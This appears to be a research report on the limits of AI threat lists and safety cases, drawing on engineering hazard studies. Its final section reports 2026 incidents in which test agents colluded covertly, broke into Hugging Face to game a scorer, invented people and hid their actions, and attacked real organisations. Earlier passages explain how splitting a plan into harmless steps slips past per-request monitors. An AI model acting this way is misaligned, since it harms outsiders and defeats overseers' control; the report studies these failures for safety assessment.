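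A bounding analysis doesn't work for unknown omissions, because the analyst has nothing to bound. For these, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections such as safety margins. They also recommend monitoring and corrective action as part of addressing completeness. Even the worst case for a known omission depends on what people can imagine, since under the guidance an outcome is credible only if relevant experts can believe it.

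The Commission asks for more justification when the calculated risk is close to the limit than when it is far below. This is reasonable, because a wide margin leaves room for risks omitted from the model. But the margin only covers omitted risks smaller than itself, and the calculated risk may be low because the analyst left out the largest contributor.

Accident records offer a rough check on these assessments. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), by the physicist Suvrat Raju, argues that the record rules out the nuclear industry's calculated accident frequencies with very high confidence. By 2011, reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, while assessments commonly put core damage at between one per 10,000 and one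 per 100,000 reactor-years.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the accidents are counted. A single tsunami disabled the three Fukushima reactors, so it may be fairer to count three accidents than five. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents over that period would be about 18%, so the record would not be very surprising. At one in 100,000, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. Defenders of the assessments can also argue that the worldwide record mixes very different designs and safety standards. Raju considered differences over time and between regions, and argued that no reasonable allowance for them would change his conclusion.

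Even a clear mismatch between what experts expected and what happened would not prove that their list was incomplete, because they may have listed the hazard but underestimated it. Fukushima's engineers knew that a tsunami could strike the plant, but they underestimated how high it could be. To measure gaps in a list, researchers have to compare its entries with other lists or with actual incidents.

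### Comparing two lists of the same hazards

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues had two groups list the risks in the same London service, a set of community clinics for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used hazard analysis methods before. One group used SWIFT, a form of structured brainstorming in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each step. The other used HFMEA, the healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which participants work out how each step could fail and rate the likelihood and severity of each failure. Both groups had the same facilitators and diagram of the service.

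The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group found 72 in six hours. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the other list, 11 had a partial match, and 33 had none. Of the HFMEA risks, 16 had a full match, 14 had a partial match, and 42 had none.

The overlap between two lists of risks can give an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. A small overlap suggests a large population. Counting partial matches as half, Potts and colleagues estimated that the service had about 190 risks. The two lists together contained roughly 110 distinct risks, which would leave around 80 on neither.

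This estimate is rough. It assumes that the two groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find, but some risks are obvious to everyone, and sharing a diagram leads both groups to look in the same places. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimated total too small. Errors in matching risks across the lists could push the estimate either way, and the two researchers who compared them agreed only moderately at first.

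Some of the missing hazards had been rated as serious. The HFMEA group gave 12 hazards its highest risk rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match. Those seven included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose. Yet nine of the ten participants said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Experts' confidence in their list may therefore be a poor guide to how complete it is, although ten people are too few to be sure.

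Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and discussions at the service's governance board. These had identified poor communication with family doctors and other health services as a major danger, but both lists largely omitted it. The diagram covered only what the service controlled, so it didn't prompt either group to look at the points where patients moved between organisations. The HFMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it didn't fit the method. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the service takes blood samples.

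An AI threat model can have the same weakness if the team writing it starts from what the developer controls. The team may examine the model and its safeguards closely but neglect the organisations that use the model. A second team working from the same description of the system will not correct this.

### Comparing lists with incidents

Other studies have checked lists against hospitals' own incident reports. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two teams that had used FMEA on the prescribing, giving and monitoring of two antibiotics. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) checked an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at an English cancer centre and compared the result with an earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues.

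| Study | Process | Reported incidents | Of a kind not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two hospital antibiotics | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Targeted radiotherapy | 33 | 13 (39%) |

The three results are close, but the percentages depend on how broadly the analysts worded their entries. A list with the single entry "something goes wrong in planning" would miss very little, but it would be too vague to be useful. Gilmore and Rowbottom used 36 entries for a whole treatment process, while published lists for radiosurgery, another form of radiotherapy, range from 86 to 409 entries. Staff also reported incidents voluntarily, so nobody knows how the lists would compare with all the errors that occurred.

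The antibiotic teams' omissions are more striking because the information was already available. The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams met in 2009. Seven of the nine incidents they missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of failure in the hospitals' database.

The radiotherapy list had a similar gap. Of its 13 misses, nine were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were scheduled images that staff failed to take. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their discussions had concentrated on wrong actions and neglected delays and omissions. Only one of the 13, a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable, seems to have been beyond what a careful team could foresee.

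Most of these misses were minor. The unexpected radiotherapy incidents had low average severity in both studies, and none of the 38 that Gilmore and Rowbottom examined led to reported harm. Experts may do better with the worst hazards because they think about them more. The incident studies contain too few severe events to test this, and the disagreement over the 12 top-rated hazards at the warfarin clinics is a reason to doubt it.

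Combining methods should help, since each finds something that another misses, but few teams do it. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of the 62 studies used a single method and 12 used two.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

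The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaping fuel had touched a very hot air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. The danger had built up over decades, as each change to the aircraft made the earlier ones more dangerous. The original design included a hot-air duct, engineers later added a cooling system that used more hot air, and mid-air refuelling then created another way for fuel to escape.

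The safety case listed the possibility that fuel and hot air could meet in that compartment, but it failed partly because it did not identify the fire risk that refuelling had created. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. The project team then had to settle these, and it accepted the fuel and hot air hazard because it considered a fuel leak there improbable.

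Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and Feakins warns that AI safety cases could have the same problem. A longer list would not have prevented this part of the failure, because the hazard was already listed. Somebody needed to test the reason for closing the entry. For AI, that means a regulator has to examine the threats a developer has dismissed as well as look for those it has overlooked.

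Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose a risk case for AI that is separate from the safety case. Feakins objects that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected them. This objection weakens any claim that separate risk cases are established practice, but it doesn't show that a second team would find nothing.

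### Forecasts of AI misuse

Around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI and outside researchers worried particularly about political disinformation. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had since stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

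Neither example was hard to imagine. Spam was decades old, and much of the error lay in judging which kinds of misuse would be most common. That error still had practical effects, because OpenAI had first designed its rules and detection tools around the misuse it expected.

Disinformation did occur later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, none of which appeared to have gained a much larger audience by using its models. In October 2025 it reported that attackers were mostly adding AI to existing methods to work faster. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. These were familiar crimes, but the agent did work that would once have needed a skilled team.

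The published cases mostly involve known harms that became easier or more common, which gives some support to relying on a list of hazards. But companies can only publish the misuse they detect, and they build their detection tools partly from their existing threat models, so a new kind of misuse is less likely to appear in their reports than an old one. The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents acted in ways nobody had asked for, are discussed separately below.

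### What carries over to AI

The mistakes in these lists came from the people who made the lists, so people assessing AI can expect to make the same ones. They may define the system too narrowly, overlook failures to act, or assume that a long safe record makes a detailed check unnecessary. They also have less earlier work to build on. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published AI risk scenarios usually deal with one domain, such as cyberattacks, and seldom follow the whole chain from the source of danger to the harm.

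Miss rates from hospitals or power plants are likely to understate the danger when a person or an AI system is looking for a route the list missed. Suppose a list covers 90% of the workable routes to some harm. If accidents happen at random and every route is equally likely, one in ten will come by an unlisted route. But a person who wants to cause the harm, and finds the listed routes blocked, has a reason to look for the others. If he finds one, the list hasn't protected anyone from him. A capable AI system pursuing a goal could do the same.

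Those industries could also improve their lists by learning from small failures. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four entries after reading their incident reports. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a more regular process, in which a safety officer checks whether each newly reported problem, including near misses, belongs in the risk assessment. This works only if people act on the warnings. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, almost two years before the fatal fire, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have alerted those responsible.

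AI developers can learn in this way about spam and fraud, which happen often and usually leave time to respond. They can learn much less this way about catastrophes, because the first example may be the one the safety case was supposed to prevent. Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence if developers record and share them. But while a radiotherapy clinic may run the same process for years as its list of hazards improves, an AI developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may be able to cause harm in ways the old one couldn't.

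## How could better planning or wider knowledge lead to a route that no one listed?

An AI system could find an unlisted route because it plans better than its assessors or because it knows about more fields than they do. Each advantage weakens a different part of the inability argument. Better planning undermines Clymer and colleagues' sixth premise, that the red team can find routes about as well as the system and its users can. Wider knowledge undermines the belief that a panel of experts, each covering one domain, will cover every route. Developers rely on this belief when they use specialists' judgment to support a list of threats, as Goemans and colleagues propose.

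Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a system's planning ability, but that test would cover only part of the problem. A system that plans badly may still know a great deal, and a user can ask it for ideas and do the planning himself.

### Longer plans, ordinary steps and fallbacks

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With 20 options at each step, there are 8,000 three-step plans and 64 million six-step plans. Nobody can check them all, so assessors mostly consider short or familiar plans. A better planner discards unpromising options early and uses the time saved to look further ahead.

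A long plan can also consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. Thousands of businesses rent servers, hire translators and ask suppliers for quotes every day. An assessor who works from a list of dangerous actions will not find these on it, and monitoring software that checks each request separately is unlikely to block them, because recognising the danger requires seeing how the steps fit together.

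Fallback plans matter most for routes that assessors have considered and dismissed. Suppose a route has ten steps and each works 80% of the time. The whole route succeeds about 11% of the time, so an assessor might reasonably call it unworkable. If the planner has a second method for every step, also with an 80% chance, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole route about 66% of the time. This assumes that the two methods fail independently and that a failed attempt doesn't use up the money or alert anyone. Real plans often break both assumptions. Still, an assessor who rejects a route because something would probably go wrong is assuming that the planner would then give up. Fallbacks also weaken proxy tasks, because the planner may have a way around a step that looked unavoidable.

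In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) see a basic difference between AI systems and the machinery for which engineers developed risk assessment. An engineer can diagram how a failed pump or valve might lead to an accident, but an AI system, unlike a pump, might look for a route that is missing from the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that assessors cannot treat the probability of failure as fixed, because it can change as the system discovers new options.

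### Joining findings from separate fields

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which patients lose blood flow to their fingers and toes, typically in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about search software for biologists, describes his method. He first searched the research on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. He then searched the research on those properties of blood, leaving out every title that mentioned Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He combined these findings to suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed in print.

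The articles that supported the link between fish oil and Raynaud's were in the same medical libraries, but researchers in each field did not read or cite the other's work. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) explains that such knowledge stays undiscovered because specialists in one field are unaware of those in another. The problem has probably grown since then, because each scientist sees a smaller part of the literature as it expands. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* also raises this concern.

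Doctors at Albany Medical College later tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil capsules. In a letter to a journal, Swanson reported the researchers' conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the narrowing of blood vessels that causes an attack.

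This was one small trial, and few researchers followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about methods for searching the literature, one was the trial, and one reported no significant benefit for patients whose Raynaud's was part of another illness. Swanson's case is therefore better evidence that published work contains untested ideas worth testing than that fish oil is a good treatment. He later found other links, including one between magnesium and migraine. Bekhuis also lists viruses as weapons among the subjects Swanson studied this way, so the method can find dangers as well as treatments.

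### How many combinations are there?

Suppose the knowledge relevant to causing harm is spread over 200 specialties. They form 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. A single panel that spent one working day on each combination would need about 80 years for the pairs and more than 5,000 years for the groups of three.

Developers usually consult experts field by field, with biologists reviewing biological threats and security engineers reviewing cyberattacks. Even a mixed panel of 20 specialists, each from a different field, can cover only 190 pairs of fields, which is less than 1% of the 19,900 pairs that 200 fields can form. A language model has read about all 200 fields, so it can combine knowledge from any two of them.

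Most combinations of fields would not produce a route to catastrophe. For example, it is hard to think of one that would require knowledge of both dentistry and medieval history. The count therefore measures how large the search is, but not how much danger it would find.

Wren's work shows how hard it is to pick out useful combinations. He processed almost 13 million records of medical articles and linked any two terms, such as a gene and a disease, that appeared in the same record. Only about 0.2% of the roughly 6.4 billion possible pairs had appeared together, but nearly every term was connected to nearly every other through a third, because common terms like "blood" link to so many. When Wren ranked the terms connected with Raynaud's by how many links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined method put it 1,512th. Doctors already knew about some of the higher-ranked links,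 but a researcher working down the list would still have had to check many others before reaching Swanson's idea.

Wide knowledge therefore helps a system only if it can also judge which combinations are promising. Swanson could do this for blood and fish oil with a library catalogue and his own reasoning. How well AI systems do it needs to be tested by experiment. Wren's rankings relied on counting words, so they don't show what a modern language model can do.

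Assessors can also use judgment to shorten the search. If they pick ten plainly dangerous fields and consider only pairs that include at least one of them, 1,945 pairs remain, which a large organisation could work through. This would miss any harm that comes from combining two ordinary fields. Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting from the system's capabilities, knowledge and tools, then asking what harm could follow. They describe this procedure as sampling hazards, so although it doesn't limit assessors to the usual list of domains, it does not guarantee that they will find every harm.

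The red team can also ask the AI system itself for dangerous combinations. This narrows the gap between the team and human attackers, who would be using the same system. However, thousands of users over a year will try more questions than a small team can in a few weeks. The method is also less reassuring if the system has harmful aims of its own, because it could withhold its best ideas.

### Mirror-image bacteria

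Biologists went through a similar search when they recognised the danger of mirror-image bacteria. These organisms do not exist, but their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, as a left glove is of a right. Chemists had been making mirror-image proteins since the early 1990s, and some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror-image cell one day. *Wired* discussed the possible dangers in 2010, but research continued for years before anyone assessed them thoroughly.

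In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many of them had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They concluded that mirror bacteria could do exceptional harm to people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create them unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror-image cell and stopped.

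The group needed several kinds of expertise to reach this view. Synthetic biologists could say how far the research had come, immunologists could judge whether the body would resist such an infection, and ecologists whether anything in nature would keep the bacteria in check. Researchers in any one of these fields could work for years without seeing the whole problem.

The case is good evidence that experts can be slow to assess a danger that crosses their fields, but weaker evidence that they can't find such dangers at all. A magazine had already raised the idea, and the scientists issued their warning when they thought building a mirror-image bacterium was still at least a decade away. AI developers would usually have much less time to convene the right people.

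### Is a complete list impossible in principle?

Some writers argue that no list could cover the strategies of a system more intelligent than the people who wrote the list. The argument comes from science fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do without being that clever. The anecdote appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, part of an online reference work on AI largely written by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

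Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the same thought to real machines. He wrote that writers who tried to imagine a future with superhuman intelligence felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Each day for the jailers would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

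Arbital uses the chess computer Deep Blue to make the argument more precise. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance, but they did know that it would try to win. Arbital concludes that people can be more confident about the result of a capable system's actions than about the actions themselves.

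Arbital then describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. Both programs will surprise the observer equally often, but an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed. Similarly, if a capable system chooses a strategy that isn't on the assessors' list, they should take that choice as a reason to think the strategy works better than the listed ones.

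*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict all of its decisions.

Even if the proof is sound, assessors may still be able to list everything a system might do. A chess player may be unable to predict which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose, but he can easily list all 20. Likewise, assessors don't need to know which route a system would take if they have covered every route. Showing that they can't list every route requires a further assumption about the system's environment.

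Yudkowsky supplies this assumption in *rich domain*. A domain is rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not let them easily exclude the outcome in question. Noughts and crosses is not rich as an abstract game, because a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw. But every real game takes place in a room, and *real is rich* lists things a chess player could do there to win besides playing good chess, such as bribing the opponent with candy or switching the pieces when nobody is looking. The system that deleted the answer file in the test described by Gekker and colleagues also succeeded by doing something the designers had not counted as part of the test.

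The argument is therefore strongest for systems that act on the internet or deal with many people, and weakest for a system that can only choose from a short list of outputs. Even then, someone has to check that the system can't affect anything except through those outputs.

Yampolskiy's proof also assumes that the person predicts by reasoning alone. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader points out that somebody could, in theory, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations with pen and paper. That would take far too long, but a second computer could do it. Assessors do something similar when they run an AI system in a test environment and watch what it does. But they see its choices only in the situations they set up, and it may have other options elsewhere.

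The proof covers only systems smarter than any person, but less capable systems can also surprise their assessors. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system could be less able than people overall and still find strategies they miss, because it searches in places that people find difficult. So an assessor can't conclude that a list of routes is complete just because the system is less intelligent overall than the people who wrote the list.

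Critics of the argument reply that much about a superior intelligence would still be predictable. Yampolskiy quotes several of them and accepts that people could do better than guess at random. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics at least exclude some possibilities. For example, no system will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball to illustrate a limit on planning. A tiny uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball hits, so nobody can predict the path any further.

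These limits are real but often too loose to help. Most catastrophes that worry assessors would break no law of physics. A planner also doesn't have to foresee everything at the start if it can act, see what happens and adjust, as a pinball player does with the flippers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence from the values they gave it. That may be true, but a developer who relies on it is now arguing that the system is trustworthy rather than incapable of harm.

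Arbital also describes a stronger form of the problem, in which people would not recognise a good strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the eleventh century might understand cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he would lack the science that explains why it works. By contrast, a doctor who saw the findings behind Swanson's link side by side could understand at once why fish oil might help. When a danger comes from combining published findings, specialists can usually check the idea once someone suggests it. The stronger form needs facts that people do not yet have. Discovering the facts behind the air conditioner took centuries of experiments as well as thought, and building one took factories and electricity.

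### From an idea to a catastrophe

Carrying out a route may be much harder than finding it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer would not need a complete map of future threats if it had a robust argument that its new models could not exploit unanticipated ones. The difficulty of carrying out a route could be one basis for such an argument.

Some invented figures show when these difficulties matter most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list omits a workable route, a 50% chance that someone who wants to cause harm finds it, and a 2% chance that he then succeeds. The unlisted term u is the product of these chances, or 0.1%. If an AI system made it certain that he would find the route, u would double to 0.2%. If it instead raised his chance of success to 20%, u would rise tenfold to 1%. In this example the critics are right that ideas are easy to come by. But if his chance of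 finding the route without AI had been one in a thousand, help with finding it could have multiplied u by hundreds.

There are good reasons to think physical projects rarely succeed. Sellers of the necessary equipment and materials may ask questions or refuse to sell. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. Experiments fail for unforeseen reasons, and each failure causes delay. Better planning can reduce the number of failures, but planning alone cannot make a cell culture grow faster.

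Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience perform tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 participants eight weeks to attempt the tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI systems ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

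Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system.

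The AI group showed signs of a benefit short of full success. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task of keeping cells alive, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. AI therefore seems to have reduced trial and error, at least in that task, where novices did best.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

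Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they did not ask anyone to join the separate tasks into a complete project. But participants also faced restrictions that an attacker would not, since they had to work alone, could not study at home, and had only four hours of training in using AI. The AI systems in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

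Hong and colleagues told all participants what to produce, which is their study's most important limit for unlisted routes. They measured help with a known task, so their results do not show whether AI helps people think of a new one. They also studied novices, whereas a skilled scientist might need no help in the laboratory but gain a great deal from an idea that connects their field to another.

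The obstacles also vary between routes. An attacker who works entirely through software can copy his tools for almost nothing and may be able to try again within minutes of a failure, so trial and error, which used up the novices' eight weeks, is much less of a barrier. Some routes do not need an attacker. The people most likely to build a mirror-image bacterium were trained scientists with laboratories, funding and good intentions, and for years they did not know how dangerous it might be.

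## Have AI systems already found routes that their assessors had not listed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Within a month, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had disclosed incidents in their own tests.

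The implications of these cases for an inability argument depend on what the assessors missed. If the agents used a technique that nobody had listed, no proxy task would have measured it. If they used a familiar technique for an unfamiliar reason, or combined familiar steps in a new way, the tests may still have covered the skills involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well models can exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off safeguards used in its public products, relying instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. An internal research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of what followed, according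 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents persuaded others that had little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but tell the group something useful. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

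People who studied the attack disagree about why the agents carried it out. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with tests of this kind, which fits that view. OpenAI also describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

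Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and the group had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But the agents expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, and they hoped that other people's test runs on Hugging Face would show how to fool it. OpenAI had never added such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

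Both accounts say the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither describes damaging Hugging Face as a goal. Wijk and colleagues worked from records OpenAI supplied, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI tools to search these records and warn that the tools were often unreliable.

OpenAI had prepared for parts of this. Cybersecurity was one of its tracked categories, ExploitGym measured the relevant skill, and the controls on the test environment were meant to stop unauthorised connections. OpenAI calls the coordination among agents unexpected, but some of its staff had already seen it. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the same service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run that was using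 the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

After the service failed in early July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not recognised the significance of the messages. The coordination was therefore a near miss that the company recorded but did not act on in time, like the burst duct on the earlier Nimrod.

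### Outsiders drawn into tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the agents only narrowly failed.

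Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing models because a single agent accounted for most of the actions. That agent had also left accounts and instructions in public, which later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not anticipate that they would use it to target people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Clymer and colleagues' fifth premise requires a system to remain unable to do the dangerous tasks for as long as the argument is in use, and AISI kept relying on its older judgement after this had stopped being true. AISI also had not told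 the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to think they could not succeed within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. In six runs, models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left them connected to the internet. The models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws.

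In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package, believing this was part of the exercise. It needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. After several failed attempts to raise money for the phone number, it found an email provider that did not require one. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model did not know existed. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An assessor who had checked only whether the model could pay for a phone number would have wrongly concluded that it could not publish the package.

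Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the runs in which the model never learned that its targets were real. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, since that model recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company and carried on. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

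In October 2026, ARTEX, an AI security tool developed outside the large AI companies, took customer data from the American company WorkOS, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A researcher who had been testing the tool said it had left its test environment by accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an independent firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has published an explanation of how it got out.

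### Familiar methods, unfamiliar circumstances

| Case | Kind of action | What the assessors had prepared for | What they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Breaking into servers | Skilled hacking by a model, unauthorised connections | Hundreds of agents working together, and an attack on a company to learn about a test |
| AISI | Planting malicious code, deceiving people | Hacking ability with internet access | Agents turning on people who had no part in the exercise |
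| Anthropic | Basic break-ins, a malicious package | Hacking ability inside a simulation | An open connection, and a victim that the model had not chosen |

The assessors' lists were adequate if what matters in a threat model is the means of harm. For years, people had been breaking into servers, planting malicious code and inventing false identities. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, but finding and exploiting flaws is a listed skill, which ExploitGym is designed to measure. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

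On this reading, the failures were in isolation, monitoring, and decisions such as letting the June run continue. Anthropic would not have learned from a longer list of harms that its test environment was connected to the internet. An episode from September supports this view. IBTimes UK reports that, according to California's legal complaint against OpenAI, an agent left its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI already knew about this kind of escape and had strengthened its security. Its monitoring detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a person stopped it.

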